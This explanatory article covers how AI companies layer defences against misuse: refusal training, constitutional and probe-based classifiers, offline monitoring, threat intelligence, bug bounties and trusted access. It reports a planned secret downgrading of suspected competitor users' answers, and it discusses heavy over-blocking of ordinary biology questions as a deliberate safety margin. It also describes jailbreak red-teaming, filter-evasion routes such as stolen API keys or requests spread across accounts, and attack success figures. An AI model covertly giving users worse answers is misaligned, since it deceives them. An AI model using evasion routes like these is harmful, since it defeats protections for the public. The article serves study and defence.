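# Layered safeguards against AI misuse: how real-time filters, threat intelligence and bug bounties work together

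## What are AI companies trying to prevent, and which safeguards do they combine?

Companies that sell access to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, protect them against misuse. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause serious harm; a model that goes wrong by itself is a separate problem. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse more difficult, easier to detect or shorter-lived. Safeguards range from how a company trains its model to the rewards it pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

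The best-known developers are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026). Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), study and test the companies' models.

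### Weapons and cyberattacks

Most work on safeguards against AI misuse aims to keep people who do not act for a state from acquiring chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, according to GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*.

With weapons, the concern is uplift, meaning how much further a model takes an attacker than the tools already available. Measured uplift depends on which tools serve as the baseline. Researchers quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, while Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses the tools of 2023 as its baseline. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* reports that models can write laboratory instructions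 and help find out why an experiment failed, but that how much this adds to the real risk remains very uncertain because producing such weapons is hard in practice.

During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra protections because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). (The International AI Safety Report is a review of the science by more than 100 experts, which governments initiated at a summit in 2023.) The tests did not establish that the models could provide such help, and there is some evidence against it. In a 2025 laboratory study, AI models did not help novices perform better. An analysis of the study by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, listed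 in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models had often given wrong advice. The result may not hold for later models.

The evidence of actual use is firmer for cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. It cites one developer's November 2025 report of an intrusion in which the attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort. It also finds it unclear whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, since a rise in recorded attacks could come from better detection. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, for surveillance and for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

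Cyber misuse is also the harder of the two to separate from legitimate work. Attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws, whether to exploit or repair them, so a company that blocks every question about these flaws hampers the people who protect systems.

### Why a model trained to refuse can still be jailbroken

The oldest safeguard is refusal training. Developers show a model examples of requests it should decline, or reward it when human raters or other AI systems approve of its answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities alone.

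In ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, Ben Hayum traces the weakness to how a model learns the boundary between what it should answer and what it should decline. The model learns this boundary from training examples that cover only a tiny part of everything a person might type, so the boundary is approximate and some harmful requests fall on the wrong side. Developers can move the boundary by training the model on the ones they discover, but they cannot find them all.

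A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. Universal jailbreaks are far harder to find once a company has added other defences. Anthropic once challenged the public to get answers to eight prohibited questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of its filters. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four did so on all eight.

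Attackers do much better against refusal training alone. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025 and found that attackers who had ten tries at a prompt injection, an input written to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports a more recent test by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. Investigators asked four leading chatbots to help plan attacks. All four refused at first, but each produced a plan in under 12 hours. The scenarios involved explosives and the electricity grid, so the result is better evidence about refusals in general than about the special protections companies have built against biological weapons.

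Some developers filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but the same biology that would help an attacker modify a pathogen also helps researchers develop vaccines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model may also piece together a dangerous capability from material that looked harmless item by item.

### Layers with holes in them

Since no single measure is reliable, companies combine several so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a "Swiss cheese" diagram. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The slices are, in order, training, protections around the deployed product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist or recover from harm. The last is mostly outside the companies' control.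 According to Hindustan Times, RAND's version of that slice includes screening purchases of the materials needed for a weapon. How much protection the layers add depends on whether their holes fall in different places, which is not guaranteed.

The companies' own layers are easier to follow when one sorts them by what they do.

| Job | Layer | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests |
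| Prevent | Real-time filters | Classifiers (models that sort text into harmful or harmless) check requests and answers as they pass, and can block them |
| Detect | Offline monitoring | Slower, more thorough classifiers go through stored conversations |
| Detect | Threat intelligence | Analysts gather evidence about attackers and their methods, from the company's traffic and from forums and black markets |
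| Detect | Bug bounties | The company pays outsiders who report jailbreaks |
| Respond | Patches | Engineers retrain or adjust the filters against a jailbreak they have learned of |
| Respond | Bans and withdrawal of access | The company closes an account, ends a customer's special permissions or takes a model offline |

Anthropic described much the same scheme when it introduced its layers in May 2025. It aimed to make the system harder to jailbreak, detect the jailbreaks that still occur, and use them to improve the defences. Trusted access applies across the table. Under this arrangement, a company loosens its filters for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, because a vaccine laboratory or a security firm may have good reason to ask for what the filters block. Blocking such a request is a false positive, and every company has to decide how many false positives it will accept.

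Suppose a man with a science degree, no laboratory experience and an ordinary account wants to make a biological weapon. He asks his question plainly, and the model refuses. He then tries a jailbreak he found on the internet. If the jailbreak defeats the refusal training, one filter still checks his request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

If the jailbreak gets past both filters, the attacker has one answer but needs many more. That answer is probably worse than the one the model would give without safeguards, since most of the jailbreaks Anthropic has studied made the model's answers less detailed or less accurate. The company keeps a record of the conversation, and a more powerful classifier checks it later, when no user is waiting for a reply. The company cannot take back the answer, but it can then review the account and close it. In severe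 cases, the Frontier Model Forum notes, it can also go to the police.

Other people probably know the jailbreak too, and one of them may report it for a reward, which ranged from $1,500 to $26,000 in Anthropic's 2025 programme. A contractor who watches forums and black markets may also find it. Engineers then generate many variations on it and train the filter to recognise them, which Anthropic says it can often do in one to ten days. When the man returns the following week, his jailbreak no longer works, and he has to start again with another, perhaps on a new account.

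All of this works only if he comes back, because someone who needed a single answer would have left with it before monitoring, bounties or patches had any effect.

### An attacker who needs help for months

Anthropic built its protections around an attacker who has to keep coming back for answers. It set out this threat model, its account of who might attack and how, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of rules called AI Safety Level 3. The attacker has a basic scientific or technical education, at about the level of an undergraduate degree. Anthropic consulted specialists from SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and elsewhere, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the attacker's task as one that demands a lot of knowledge and skill, is prone to failure and often has a bottleneck. Anthropic expects the process to take weeks or months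 and the attacker to need dozens of answers during that time.

If that is right, the goal is to deny sustained access. A jailbreak that works only once leaves a novice stuck at the next failed step, and so does one that returns vague or wrong instructions. The dangerous jailbreak is universal and leaves the quality of the answers largely intact. Slower layers are then valuable too, because a ban in the second week or a patch on the eighth day can stop a project meant to last three months.

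Anthropic says it aims to identify the likeliest routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in them. It does not claim to stop every attempt, and it believes it cannot yet estimate the risk of catastrophe with confidence. It expects highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on one day in five to ten, or fewer, though this is a forecast by the company that built the defences. Over a 90-day project, one day in five to ten would still leave a patient attacker 9 to 18 days to work. The case for these safeguards therefore also depends on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse to some degree, or on monitoring to catch the attacker on the days when he gets through.

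The attacker might avoid public jailbreaks altogether. Anthropic considers that he could:

- find a universal jailbreak himself, or buy one
- exploit a trusted customer's access
- steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, or use a copy that another thief has released
- ask only about topics that look harmless.

Anthropic judges all of these unlikely, but some of its reasons are stronger than others. Someone with a private jailbreak would have to stay well ahead of everyone else looking for one, including people the company pays to report what they find, which is a real obstacle. For the harmless-looking questions, Anthropic's reason is that it designed its classifiers to block them, but that doesn't show how often they succeed.

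Anthropic says its safeguards offer less protection against some threats. One is any plot that needs only a little guidance. Anthropic says a novice might quickly get a good plan and then carry it out without the model, and it is not confident about how likely this is. Its filters would still apply, but few of its other safeguards would help. Another such threat is a type of weapon it did not prepare for; its real-time filters initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also says these measures are not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

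This threat model does not cover cyberattacks, and its central assumption probably fits them less well. An intruder can use working code the day he gets it, and many intruders are already skilled. Monitoring and patches therefore have less time to make a difference, so filters and decisions about who gets access matter more.

### Models that anyone can download

Nearly every layer in the table depends on the model running on computers the company controls. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them privately. The developer then cannot monitor conversations, close accounts or force a patch on copies people already have. Businesses that build products on an open-weight model can add their own filters, but malicious users who run the model themselves will not.

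Refusal training remains in a model's weights when they are shared, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that further training can undo it, sometimes with just dozens of harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to restore dangerous knowledge that had been erased after training. Filtering the training data beforehand appears to hold up better, though the same researchers call protections for open-weight models immature overall.

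A November 2025 estimate put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a closed model's safeguards keep a given level of capability from malicious users for some months, after which they may be able to download a comparable model without any of those safeguards.

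## How do real-time filters decide what to block?

Classifiers used as real-time filters score how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful, and stop the exchange when the score passes a threshold. What they block depends partly on rules people wrote and partly on where the company sets the threshold. Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers and described them in research papers in January 2025 and January 2026.

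### From written rules to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English that sorts subjects into permitted and prohibited. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives examples from the one for chemical weapons. Explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications are permitted, while acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals is prohibited. The permitted list keeps the classifier from refusing too much, because it supplies examples of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

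A classifier learns from labelled examples, which Anthropic generates with language models. A helpful-only model, a version without safeguards, writes requests that span the categories in the constitution and then answers them. Another model removes the cases where the first model refused. Each example starts from a known category, so Anthropic knows whether to label it harmful or harmless. To cover a new danger, Anthropic edits the constitution and generates a new set of examples.

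Attackers disguise their requests, so software then rewrites the examples in many ways that keep the meaning, such as translating them, paraphrasing them or copying the styles of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The software rewrites harmless examples too, which should stop the classifier from treating an odd format as proof of harm. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless text that it collected from contractors.

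It trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier reads the answer. The second task is harder because chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it. If the output classifier waited for the last word, the harmful text would already be on the screen. After every token (a word or part of a word), it therefore estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. After *k* tokens, this estimate is *p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ), where *y* = 1 means the complete answer is harmful.

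During training, Anthropic compares each of the classifier's estimates with the label of the complete answer. In use, the system permanently cuts off the answer as soon as one estimate passes the threshold. Anthropic therefore gradually shifts the training towards the highest estimate so far, so that even one false alarm in a harmless answer incurs a large penalty.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false positives on ordinary conversations with several turns. They allowed up to 5% on two other sets of requests. The company first decides how many harmless requests it is willing to block, and the share of attacks it catches follows from that limit.

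### What the first filters stopped, and what they cost

Anthropic put resistance to attack ahead of usability in its first prototype. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype, about 183 of whom took an active part, and challenged them to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gave. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attacks, nobody submitted a jailbreak that succeeded on all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for it to be usable as a product.

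The attackers did get some harmful information out. Nine of their 113 reports had substantive answers to more than six questions. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, because the attackers had mostly learned to exploit the automatic grading. The team traced one apparently complete success to a software error that had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer.

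The researchers also replayed a sample of the attack prompts against different combinations of defences. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. An input classifier brought it down to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low probably because the attackers had distorted their questions so much to get past the filters that even an unprotected model often failed to give the answer they wanted.

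A second version, which covered only chemical weapons, needed little enough computing power to be practical. Anthropic trained it from a smaller model, wrote a much longer list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. It stopped over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts that used disguises not found in its training data, compared with 14% when the model it protected ran without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, with a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, and increased the computing power needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

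These results come from different versions of the filter. Human attackers spent 3,000 hours testing the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but the paper reports only automated tests of the version that refused 0.38%.

### The public challenge and the first release

According to Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report, the four people who answered all eight questions in the company's public challenge on chemical weapons each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, with an average of 50. After answering seven questions, a participant still needed at least three hours of active work to answer the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

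A real attacker would have no grader to tell them which answers were good, and a novice would struggle to judge the answers alone. But an attacker who already had one of these four jailbreaks would not need to find it again.

The successful answers were also usually less detailed than those of a helpful-only model. The grader gave points for specific details that the helpful-only model often mentioned. On the fifth question, for example, successful jailbreaks averaged 5.1 points and the helpful-only model 8.6. Anthropic describes the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the jailbreaks scored slightly higher, 4.8 to 4.4. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants moved to the next question as soon as they passed, so some of the detail may be missing because they had no reason to continue.

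Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested the classifiers it was about to use, which covered biological weapons. In the results below, a block means the filter stopped either the request or the answer.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical virology questions | 72.3% |
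| Requests from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions disguised with known jailbreaks, about 10,000 examples | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% |

The two lowest figures are partly expected, because both sets deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions and a filter aimed at weapons should let some of the remaining material through. The last row is the most encouraging, since the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack scored 93.1% on the same material. But Anthropic already knew the disguises in the last two rows, so the figures don't measure how well the filter handles new jailbreaks. Before release, human testers found several methods that extracted relevant information from the system, though most of it was badly degraded.

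Anthropic's report acknowledges gaps between the public challenge and the product. Anthropic deployed smaller filters than the ones the public had attacked and set them to raise fewer false alarms. Both changes could make them weaker. Some questions are also much easier to jailbreak than others, and a real attacker might need the easy ones. Few people had practised against classifiers when the tests took place, because most models did not have them. Both attackers and defenders have had time to learn since then.

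### A cheaper filter that reads the whole exchange

Further testing showed that the two separate classifiers shared a weakness. Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the request, which the output classifier never saw. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older system across 695,000 attempts. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets at least half of the detail a helpful-only model would give on more than five of eight questions. Four of the jailbreaks succeeded on all eight, after an average of 27 hours of work.

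The attacks that exploited this weakness also made the model less capable, some much more than others. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its score dropped to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Given this difference, the researchers warn that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce the model's capability less.

The remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the answer alongside the request as the model writes. It had two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. It cost 50% more to run because a larger classifier had to check every answer.

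To save computing time, the researchers put a small classifier in front of the more accurate one. The small classifier reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. A false alarm at this stage uses some computing time, but the user never notices it, so the small classifier can be fairly crude as long as it misses little.

The final version replaces the small classifier with something far cheaper, a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A probe reads these numbers, multiplies each by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

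*p*(harmful) = σ(*W*ᵀψ + *b*)

Here ψ stands for the activations, *W* for the weights, *b* for a constant and σ for the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little computation. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

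Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, because scoring each token by itself would cause constant false alarms. It also gives most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm, so that the probe isn't penalized for correctly scoring the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. The two work well together because, as the researchers measured, their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. The Swiss cheese picture depends on this limited overlap between layers.

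The paper compares the four systems as follows.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

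The 3.5 in the cost column is a percentage of the older filters' cost, whereas the 23.7% in the 2025 paper was a percentage of the model's own cost. If the older filters in both papers cost about the same, the new ones add a little under 1% to the cost of running the model. The fortyfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues mention is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four.

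The newer paper also compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the older filters in the newer paper's comparison refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that drop. Its main achievement is a filter that needs very little extra compute and is no weaker.

The refusal figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The system ran in "shadow" mode, scoring conversations without interfering. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage.

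People attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. None of their jailbreaks got half the detail on all eight questions. That is a good result, but the last two rows of the vulnerability column differ by only a handful of discoveries, too few to rank the systems with confidence. A footnote about the third system in the table is more telling. Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that answered all the programme's questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

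### OpenAI starts from the topic

OpenAI also filters in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite two of its 2025 documents. A fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a monitor that needs more compute checks whether the content is dangerous. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt instead.

A topic classifier sends even biology students' homework to the second stage, which costs money. A classifier that looks for jailbreaks can send on less, but it has to use very little computation to recognise hostile intent that attackers work hard to hide. Nobody appears to have tested the two designs against the same attacks, so it is unclear which is stronger. The paper's comparison with other companies does not cover Google's filters for Gemini.

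Like Anthropic, OpenAI has added classifiers that read a model's activations, starting with GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It combines them with refusal training and offline detection. OpenAI strengthened its protections again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, because Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for grading dangerous abilities. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra resists jailbreaks substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

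### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible. Its meaning depends on how rare attackers are, and a made-up example shows why.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day, it therefore flags 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Although the filter is very accurate by most standards, only 0.9% of the roughly 10,095 requests it flags are malicious.

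If a second check reads only the flagged requests, and it confirms 95% of the malicious ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 90 attacks remain blocked and the false positives fall from 10,000 to 100. Nearly half of all blocks are then correct. However, five more attacks get through, because a request is now blocked only if both checks flag it.

The company can catch those attacks by making the first stage flag more requests. Suppose it now flags 5.5% of harmless requests, about the share that Anthropic's probe passes on, and catches 99 of the 100 attacks. The second check then screens about 550,000 harmless requests and wrongly blocks 5,500 of them.

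| | One filter | Second check added | More suspicious first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, of 100 | 95 | 90 | 94 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 10,000 | about 100 | about 5,500 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 0.9% | 47% | 1.7% |

When the first stage is set to flag more requests, the service blocks nearly as many attacks as the single filter did and about half as many harmless requests. It refuses about 0.056% of all traffic, close to the rate Anthropic measured. The example assumes that the two stages' errors are independent. If the same disguise gets past both, the second stage still removes false alarms, but flagging more requests at the first stage recovers fewer attacks.

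The figure of 100 malicious requests in 10 million is an assumption, because the number a real service receives is unknown. But even with ten times as many malicious requests, more than nine in ten of the single filter's flags would still be wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to withhold one answer, but it is poor grounds for closing an account without investigating further.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

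Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 made this trade-off unusually visible. The model has the same underlying system as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so its filters had to block the use of those abilities. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

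Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set its blocking threshold. If requests are ranked from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between, Anthropic starts blocking among the requests that are probably harmless, before the ambiguous range begins. It calls this extra blocked range a safety margin, and only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

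The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks have only a small effect on the filter, so an attacker gets an answer that the filter would have blocked as a precaution and that does little damage. Getting answers to the requests that Anthropic worries about most takes a much better jailbreak. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier release, knowing that this would frustrate people with ordinary requests.

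Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Two are "dual use", meaning the same work can serve a defender or an attacker. Anthropic gave these examples after the model returned in July.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test a system's security, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
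| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

The boundary between the two dual-use categories depends on what other companies' models can do. If a competitor releases a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, Fable 5's ability to find the same flaws gives an attacker little extra help, and the request moves down a category. The rules therefore need regular revision even if the filter makes no mistakes. The categories also depend on facts that a conversation may not contain, such as whether the user is a security tester working under contract. A criminal can send the same request as the tester, and even a better classifier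 could not tell them apart from the text alone.

At launch, when a filter flagged a request to Fable 5, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing it, and told the user. This made false positives less harmful, since the user still got an answer, and so made a wide safety margin easier to defend. Anthropic had planned an exception for people who seemed to be building competing frontier models. Fable 5 would have given them worse answers without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics objected above all to the secrecy, and that Anthropic switched to downgrading these users openly within days.

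The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). That figure is hard to compare with the 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because one session can contain many requests and Fable 5's filters covered more subjects. Fable 5's filters were certainly much stricter, though. The day after the launch, they switched a writer at Understanding AI to the weaker model for asking "What is protein?"

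This was as much a choice as an error. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests found that the model could significantly help someone who wanted a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the filter. After the launch, the company rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, with advice from internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often.

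The change mostly helped patients, students and doctors, who could now ask about symptoms or laboratory results. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecule design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions had also stopped in the middle of a task. The number of blocked requests does not reflect this disruption.

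After a jailbreak report in June led to the model's temporary suspension, Anthropic made its cyber filters stricter and accepted more false alarms in routine programming. In September it released Fable 5.1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises users of its programming tool about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software flaws, though still not to write code that exploits them, so some requests that the filters used to block correctly are now permitted. The 60% figure therefore overstates how much better the classifier has become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

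### Trusted access for the people who get blocked

False positives fall mainly on people whose work resembles an attacker's. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a classifier wrongly flagged 17.9% of a set of advanced biology questions, even though it was part of a system designed to disrupt very few ordinary users. An average rate across all users hides this problem because it combines virologists, who may trigger the filter every day, with people who will probably never trigger it, such as those asking for recipes.

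Companies address this problem by giving some organisations trusted access. When Anthropic introduced its classifiers in 2025, it manually reviewed whether an organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information. Organisations that passed could use the model without the real-time filters on its answers.

Anthropic has since turned this arrangement into a product line. Mythos 5 went to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government. In June 2026 the project grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists.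 The life sciences programme loosens only the filters that affect professional research.

OpenAI restricted Astra in a similar way. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and warned that the general version's safeguards might flag legitimate work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The public can use Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code for weaknesses, but not to create exploits. Approved users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme will get more access later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

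So far the programmes have reached far fewer people than the filters affect. In September 2026 Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that giving a capability to only 200 organisations barely helps the industry, and that defenders need broad access to keep up with attackers. This is a fair objection to a short list of approved customers, but a weaker argument for removing the filters, since attackers would get the same access at the same time.

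Each approved account also gives attackers another way in. An attacker who steals a customer's API key, the password the customer's software uses to access the model, no longer has to defeat the classifier. Anthropic therefore sets security requirements for trusted customers, keeps monitoring how they use the model, and pays contractors to watch for leaked keys, especially in markets that sell keys from organisations with exemptions.

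## What do monitoring and threat intelligence see that a filter misses?

A real-time filter evaluates one exchange, with at most the rest of that conversation as context. It cannot detect that the same person has sent a thousand similar requests from forty accounts, or that the business behind an ordinary-looking app is cheating its customers. A company has to look at many conversations together, and connect them with evidence about who is behind them, to find this kind of misuse.

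In 2026 Anthropic banned a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude played about three in four of the people on them. During two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these invented people talked to at least 25,000 users, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for any role-play or companion app. No single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it, so a filter could have checked all of the roughly 2.36 million messages and found little to block.

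### How weak signals add up

An invented example shows why the number of requests matters. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker's request is twice as likely as anyone else's to be about scanning a network for weaknesses. Each such request then doubles the odds that the account belongs to an attacker. After *n* of them in a row, the odds are roughly

odds(attacker) = (1 / 100,000) × 2ⁿ

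After one request, the odds are 2 in 100,000, too low to justify blocking anything. After ten requests, they are about 1 in 100, and after twenty, about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

This is too optimistic for real traffic because it treats the requests as independent. A security tester under contract may send twenty of them in one morning, so the twentieth adds much less evidence than the first. An attacker can also spread the requests over twenty accounts. Each account then stays at 2 in 100,000 unless the company links the accounts.

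Much of the work therefore goes into finding connections. In one 2026 case, Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news websites to a single account, partly because they shared the same hosting. A French advertising agency was using Claude to rewrite news stories for the sites, with a political slant to suit the audience.

### Reviewing stored conversations

Besides catching individual jailbreaks, the offline classifiers let the company estimate how often its filters fail and how often they block harmless requests.

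The company also needs to know how much the monitors miss. In 2025, Anthropic planned to run them on traffic from its bug bounty, where it already knows that participants are trying to get past the filters. The share of successful participants detected would measure how well monitoring works, at least against people who don't try to hide from it.

*Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to find patterns across an account. A model condenses each interaction into a short summary. The system then analyses the summaries together for behaviour that seems harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated propaganda operation. Anthropic applies the method to possible cyberattacks and to sessions in which Claude operates a computer. The risk is that a summary leaves out the detail that mattered, particularly if the attacker has made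 every step look routine.

Analysts compare an account's activity with typical use and look into sudden spikes. A separate tool sorts conversations into broad topics, so staff can see what people use the model for without reading each conversation.

Anthropic uses both automated systems and human reviewers for enforcement. Depending on what they find, it may warn the user or close the account. It can also act during a conversation, for example by adding instructions that steer the model away from writing spam or malicious software.

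The most serious step is to tell the police or another authority. Anthropic's 2025 safety rules mention going to law enforcement "when appropriate" but don't define when that is, so the company decides. A company that reports people too readily exposes the private conversations of innocent users, such as novelists and students, to the police, but if it waits for proof, it may report someone only after they have acted.

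Intent is especially hard to establish in biology, where users often have legitimate jobs. In two cases from the 2026 report, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to design or modify toxins, largely with medical aims. Anthropic closed their accounts because they used Claude from countries where it isn't available, which is much easier to establish than how they intended to use the results.

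### Watching forums and black markets

A company's own records contain nothing about a jailbreak that people are discussing elsewhere and have not yet tried on its models. In May 2025 Anthropic listed three things that its contractors look for in outside sources:

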